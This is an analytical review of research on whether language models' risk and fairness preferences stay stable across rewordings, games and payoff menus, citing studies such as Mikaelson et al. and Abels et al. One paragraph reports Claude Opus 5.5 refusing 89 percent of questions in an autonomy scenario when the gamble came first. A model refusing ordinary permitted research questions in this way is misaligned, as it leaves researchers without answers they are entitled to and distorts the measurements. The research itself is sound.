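The most detailed recent figures on stability are about risk rather than fairness. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens (abstract points) and a gamble that paid 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure amount is its certainty equivalent, and a lower one indicates more caution. A model that maximises expected value, the average payoff over many plays, prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens, but prefers 11 sure tokens to the gamble. At 10 tokens, where the two options have equal expected value, such models usually took the sure amount, so their certainty equivalent was about 9.5.

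Mikaelson and colleagues measured stability in two ways. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of a model's certainty equivalent across repeated runs of the same prompt. Perturbation stability is the largest difference between certainty equivalents when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. They tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, such as a statement that a financial advisor would review the answer. They also changed the order of the options, the format of the reply, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. The table gives the results in tokens. For the rewordings and added sentences, the figures cover only the most similar 80 percent of versions.

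| Model | Repeated runs | Reply format | Option order | Together or one at a time | Rewordings | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

All these figures are spreads, so a larger number means a less stable model. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable" than the others. This appears to be a slip, because Opus 5 is the least stable of the four by their definitions. They also write that the other three show near-zero instability, which fits the definitions.

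OpenAI's models became steadier from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and their certainty equivalents moved towards expected value, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think the models became steadier because they moved towards expected value. A model that calculates the expected value and picks the larger number will give the same answer however the question is worded. In support of this, the earlier models were closer to expected value when they saw all eleven amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the comparison easier.

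In a separate analysis of more realistic scenarios, most of the older models calculated the expected value correctly even when they chose against it. Several of them gave the story priority over the calculation more often than their successors did. Among the answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their choices.

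Rules other than expected value can probably also produce steady answers. In some scenarios, a low outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, and models avoided it. Their certainty equivalents differed from expected value but shifted by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale when the wording changed. The shifts were 0.15 to 0.24 in scenarios where the prompt left unclear whether the model should maximise a quantity or show restraint. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation leads it to a single rule.

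A fairness test may have no such obvious rule. A gamble over tokens has one number to maximise, whereas a choice between (10, 10) and (14, 4) has at least three plausible targets. A model that maximises its own payoff picks (14, 4), while one that maximises the total or minimises the gap picks (10, 10). A slight change in wording could switch the model from one target to another, even if it makes no calculation errors. The low spreads in the table are therefore weak evidence that the same models would be stable when dividing money.

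### Who receives the tokens

In a set of tests they call the Token Sandbox, Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. The model chose for itself, for a human or for another AI, and in the last two cases it had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents for six of the nine models.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
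|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reliably distinguish between recipients. The difference is not evidence of generosity, because each question has only one recipient and the model never gives up its own tokens for someone else. A model may have learned that people tend to dislike risk and chosen accordingly.

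The results do suggest a possible problem for fairness tests. If GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the recipient in a payoff menu as well, it would weight both parties' payoffs equally and pick the highest total. It would look impartial, although it might only be adding up the numbers. An experimenter could swap the labels on the two payoffs to check whether the model ignores them, but an impartial chooser would also make the same choice after the swap. The experimenter would therefore also need comprehension questions to confirm that the model knew which payoff was its own.

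In another part of the Token Sandbox, the final number of tokens determined a payoff, which could be computing power for an AI, the strength of an adjustment that makes an AI more helpful, or money for a person at 10 dollars per token. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards more caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to the money, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none of the payoffs. The models may not have believed that anyone would deliver these payoffs, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to convince them.

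Even a model that is stable on one question can change its behaviour when the amounts grow, so a test that uses only small sums can miss the change. With gambles in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at an expected value of $10, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8 percent below the expected value. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 10 percent below to 24 percent below.

Missing answers can distort a result. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the comparison because it refused so many questions. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. If an experimenter dropped the refusals, nearly all the remaining answers would come from questions with the sure option first, and averaging over both orders would no longer remove a preference for whichever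 option came first.

### Small changes in dictator and ultimatum games

Most of the evidence on whether preferences stay stable when models actually divide something comes from older models. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, eight models played the dictator game under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's message. Most models typically split the sum evenly, whereas people in earlier experiments gave away about 28 percent on average. Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini became markedly more generous under the long system prompts that DeepSeek and xAI had written for their own chatbots, while Claude's system prompt had no significant effect.

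Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency. No other-regarding preference can explain this difference. Part of the variation may come from the measurement, because each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into numbers. DeepSeek and Claude were more consistent, staying close to an even split when the wording, amount or unit changed.

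In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from a 2011 experiment in north-east India. Participants in that experiment had divided sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000 rupees and a dictator-game version, and asked each question 150 times.

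Only five of the ten models offered a larger share in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except with the largest pot), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. If a model has the same preferences in both games, its ultimatum offer should be at least as large as its dictator offer, because the responder can reject it. Polachek and colleagues infer that the other five models failed to distinguish the games. They may be right, but the prompts also differed. Both included the point that the lowest offer would leave the proposer with the most money, but the ultimatum prompt added an argument that a money-maximising responder would accept any positive amount. That argument might lead a model to offer less in the ultimatum game even if it recognised the risk of rejection.

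In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the size of the pot should not affect the share offered, because multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies every option's utility by 10 and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. People in the Indian experiment did offer smaller shares of larger pots, so a steady decline would at least resemble human behaviour. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's shares declined steadily, but they averaged 2 percent, compared with 19 percent for people. The other models' shares rose and fell irregularly or stayed roughly flat. The swings were especially large for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Opus 4.1 and Kimi K1.5, and seem better explained by an unstable response to particular numbers than by a preference.

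Polachek and colleagues also found that nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt mentioned that the model already had 493 rupees, though for some the effect was very small. A chooser who dislikes having more than the other player, and who counts that money, should if anything offer more. Seven models became more generous when the researchers added "Respond as if you are human" near the end of the ultimatum prompt, even though the prompt already opened with the same instruction.

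An early study suggests that a model's opening generosity may be more dependable than its reactions to a partner. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. All three sent and returned points in trust games, but their responses to a partner's moves seemed random. These models are now obsolete, but the distinction between generosity and reaction still matters for reciprocity, which consists of responding to what a partner does.

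### The same models in menus and games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether weights agree across tasks. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B took fifteen tests, made up of payoff menus and similar choices, and played three games. In six of the tests, including the slider and the Equality Equivalence Test, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. The other nine measure how much the model would give up for an environmental cause. Ten of the fifteen tests come from research with people, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five.

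Each game lasted one to five rounds. Both players received 10 tokens per round, and each chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player and also pays the other player.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common-pool game, both players extract from a shared stock. Heavy extraction lowers the return for both and can make the stock collapse.

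The games also had an environmental outcome, which the researchers reported to the players but never added to their earnings. Each model played 500 versions of each game, some of which started with one player 10 or 30 tokens ahead. The researchers had each model repeat 100 of these versions ten times to measure how noisy its choices were.

Abels and colleagues assume the same utility formula in the tests and the games. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it is:

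utility = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff] − e × (payoff gap) + n × (environmental outcome)

The weight m is for money, e for inequality and n for the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and e is negative for someone who likes inequality. The altruism share divides the weight on money between the two players. At 0, only the chooser's payoff counts; at 0.5, both count equally; and at 1, only the other player's does.

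A low contribution could mean that an AI model gives little weight to its partner's payoff or that it fails to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated these weights together with several sources of error. As in other random-utility models, one parameter measures how closely choices follow utility. Others account for choosing completely at random, repeating the last move, giving later rounds too little weight, and ignoring later rounds altogether. The fifteen tests have no later rounds, so for those the researchers estimated only the first two kinds of error.

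Without any instructions about what to value, all three models had altruism shares of about 0.5 in the fifteen tests and of nearly 0 in every game. The environmental weight was also lower in the games. The inequality weight was near zero in both settings.

The difference in altruism implies very different behaviour. Suppose each token a model contributes returns 0.6 tokens to the model and gives its partner 0.8. The model loses 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes, so it should contribute if 0.8a is greater than 0.4 × (1 − a), where a is the share of weight it puts on its partner's earnings. This is true when a is above one third. In the settings Abels and colleagues used, the threshold ranges from 0.025 to 0.475 if we consider a single round, ignore the environment and convert both players' earnings at the same rate. A model with a share of 0.5 would contribute everything in all of these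 settings, and one with a share below 0.025 would contribute nothing in any of them.

In the last round, every model in every game still earned more for itself than the weights from the fifteen tests predicted. Poor planning does not explain this gap, because in the last round there is nothing left to plan for. The gap was clearest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little.

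### A partner that follows a script

The partner in these games was a script, and the prompt included its rule. Some scripts always made the same choice, while others copied the model's previous move or punished low contributions. A model might care less about a partner that mechanically follows a rule than about the passive recipient in a menu. The kind of partner can matter, since some models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game made very different offers to people and to other AIs.

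The script does not always prevent models from showing concern for the other player. When Abels and colleagues instructed models to care only about the other player's payoff, the average estimated altruism share in the games was 0.929. But the instruction may have overridden indifference that the script would otherwise cause, so this result does not show how models would treat a human partner without the instruction.

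The lower environmental weight is better evidence that something else also changed, because a model has no obvious reason to care less about the environment when its partner is scripted. Games with rounds and earnings may encourage models to pursue a high score. The environmental stakes also differed. In the tests, the money went to an unnamed environmental non-profit or was used to retire pollution permits, while in the games the environment was represented by an abstract number.

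An experimenter could separate these explanations by describing the recipient in an ordinary payoff menu as a program that follows a fixed rule. If the altruism share fell towards zero, the script would probably explain much of the gap. The experimenter could also describe the partner in a one-round public goods game as a person who has already chosen how much to contribute, while still stating the amount so that uncertainty about it could not affect the model's choice. If the share stayed near zero, the format of the game would be the more likely cause.

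### How the range of menus affects the inequality weight

The near-zero inequality weight seems to conflict with the Federal Reserve study, which inferred penalties of 1.48 to 3.68 for being ahead in eight models. The two studies tested different models, whose preferences may really differ. But a single model could also produce both results, because a game that only divides a fixed pot cannot separate inequity aversion from altruism.

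The table shows the value that two choosers place on an unequal option. One is inequity-averse, with an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0.7. The other cares almost entirely about the total, weighting both payoffs equally and subtracting only 0.05 for each unit of the gap between them. Both value an equal division of (10, 10) at 10.

| Alternative to (10, 10) | Value to the inequity-averse chooser | Value to the chooser who cares about the total |
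|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 6 | 9 |
| (14, 4) | 7 | 8.5 |
| (12, 20) | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| (20, 3) | 8.1 | 10.65 |

Both choosers pick the equal division in the first two rows. The first row is part of an ordinary dictator game with 20 units, in which every division has the same total. The second chooser is nearly indifferent between these divisions, so even a very small dislike of inequality makes it split the pot evenly. The two choosers differ only in the last two rows, where the unequal option has a larger total.

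The Federal Reserve researchers' utility formula has no term for altruism, so a penalty for being ahead has to account for all the giving. Abels and colleagues varied the price of giving and allowed for altruism, so the same even split can come from an altruism share of 0.5 and a tiny inequality weight. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, the second chooser in the table has a beta of 0.55 and an alpha of −0.45, so it appears averse to being ahead even though its utility rises when the other person gets more.

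Their formula could also have detected ordinary inequity aversion. The weight on the other's payoff, relative to the weight on money, is a − e/m when the chooser is behind and a + e/m when it is ahead. A person with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.3 has weights of −0.5 and 0.3. The formula gives similar weights, −0.4 and 0.4, when the altruism share is 0 and e/m is 0.4. Abels and colleagues also checked that the method could find a dislike of inequality when they instructed models to have one. They told models to care only about reducing the gap, which should make e equal to 1, and the average estimate was 0.982 in the games and 0.999 in the fifteen tests.

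The near-zero result is therefore reasonable evidence against strong inequity aversion in these three models, at least with the wording used. Mild aversion is harder to rule out. When Abels and colleagues instructed models to give equal weight to inequality and one other goal, with an intended e of −0.5 (a liking for inequality), the average estimate in the games was −0.27, so the estimates may understate moderate attitudes to inequality.

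### Predicting choices in another game

Abels and colleagues gave models 24 profiles describing what to value, such as only their own earnings or only the environment. They estimated weights for each profile in each game, then tested whether the weights and error parameters from one game could predict choices in another without adjustment.

The transferred estimates usually predicted the model's actual choice at least as well as an ideal planner that followed the profile's intended priorities almost without error. They did worse than the planner when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and when predicting Muse's choices in the public goods game from its behaviour in the common-pool game. Estimates from the collective-risk game best predicted choices in the other two games, perhaps because that game combines the personal sacrifice of the public goods game with the collective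 danger of the common-pool game.

This is useful evidence that something carries over from one game to another, but the model had the same written instruction in both. A model told to care only about the environment will probably behave similarly in both games because it is following that instruction. The results show that observing a model in one game can reveal the effect of an instruction the observer has not seen, but not that a model without instructions has a preference of its own that predicts its behaviour.

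The ideal planner was also easy to beat on some measures. It assigned almost no probability to any choice except the one it rated best, so it scored very badly whenever a model chose something else. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this largely explains their method's advantage on the measure that penalises confident mistakes. The transferred estimates also included the models' noise and habits, which may account for part of their success. Another test helps to separate this effect from that of the priorities by keeping the intended priorities fixed and estimating the errors afresh. Estimating the priorities as well still improved predictions on new versions of the same game, though by less. Making the same comparison between games would show how much of the transfer comes from the priorities.

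Models without instructions are consistent in one sense, since their altruism share is near zero in all three games. But if a model usually keeps what it can, assuming that it is selfish will predict most of its choices. An estimated social preference is useful only if it predicts better than that assumption. Abels and colleagues did not report how well their estimates for these models transferred between games.

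They also used one description of each game and one wording of each profile, so they compared tasks and predicted behaviour without testing whether the weights would stay the same after rephrasing. Mikaelson and colleagues tested rewording thoroughly, but caution that choices between gambles may not predict what models do as agents in situations that matter for safety.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

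A sceptic can argue from these inconsistencies that the estimated preferences are largely products of the tests. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar argument about attempts to measure whose cultural values a language model shares. Such measurements rely on the assumptions that a model's answers do not depend on the format of the question, that its agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues found problems with all three assumptions, and showed that testing only a narrow set of questions can mislead researchers.

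Their argument applies to fairness because an experimenter has just as many choices to make. The same model might look selfish as an adviser and generous as a player, or impartial when choosing from a menu and selfish in a game. If the experimenter reports only one of these results as the model's preference, the conclusion may depend on which test was chosen.

Later evidence weakens parts of the argument. Three of the four recent models in the gambling test barely reacted to dozens of changes in wording, so instability is not inevitable in language models. Instructions also had fairly reliable effects in the study by Abels and colleagues, where intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the fifteen tests. These correlations are high partly because many of the profiles were extreme, and the instructions did not always work. When told to care only about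 the environment, models had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game but only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

The sceptic has a stronger case for doubting that results from one task extend to another. The altruism share fell from one half in menus to almost zero in games, a large discrepancy that appeared in all three models. A preference may depend on the situation, as people's preferences do, but defenders then have to specify in advance which features change the preference weights. If they add a new exception after every failed prediction, the preference no longer explains anything.

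A better test would start with a model that has no instructions about what to value. The experimenter would use payoff menus to estimate the weights it gives to its own and others' payoffs, and check that these stay the same when the menus are reworded. The experimenter would then publish predictions for a different task, such as dividing computing time with another agent while both work to a deadline, and compare their accuracy with that of simple rules, such as always keeping as much as possible or always dividing equally. Suppose the estimated weights predict 78 of 100 choices correctly. If the selfish rule predicts 76, the weights have added almost nothing. If neither simple rule predicts more than 55, the menus have measured something that also guides the model's behaviour elsewhere.
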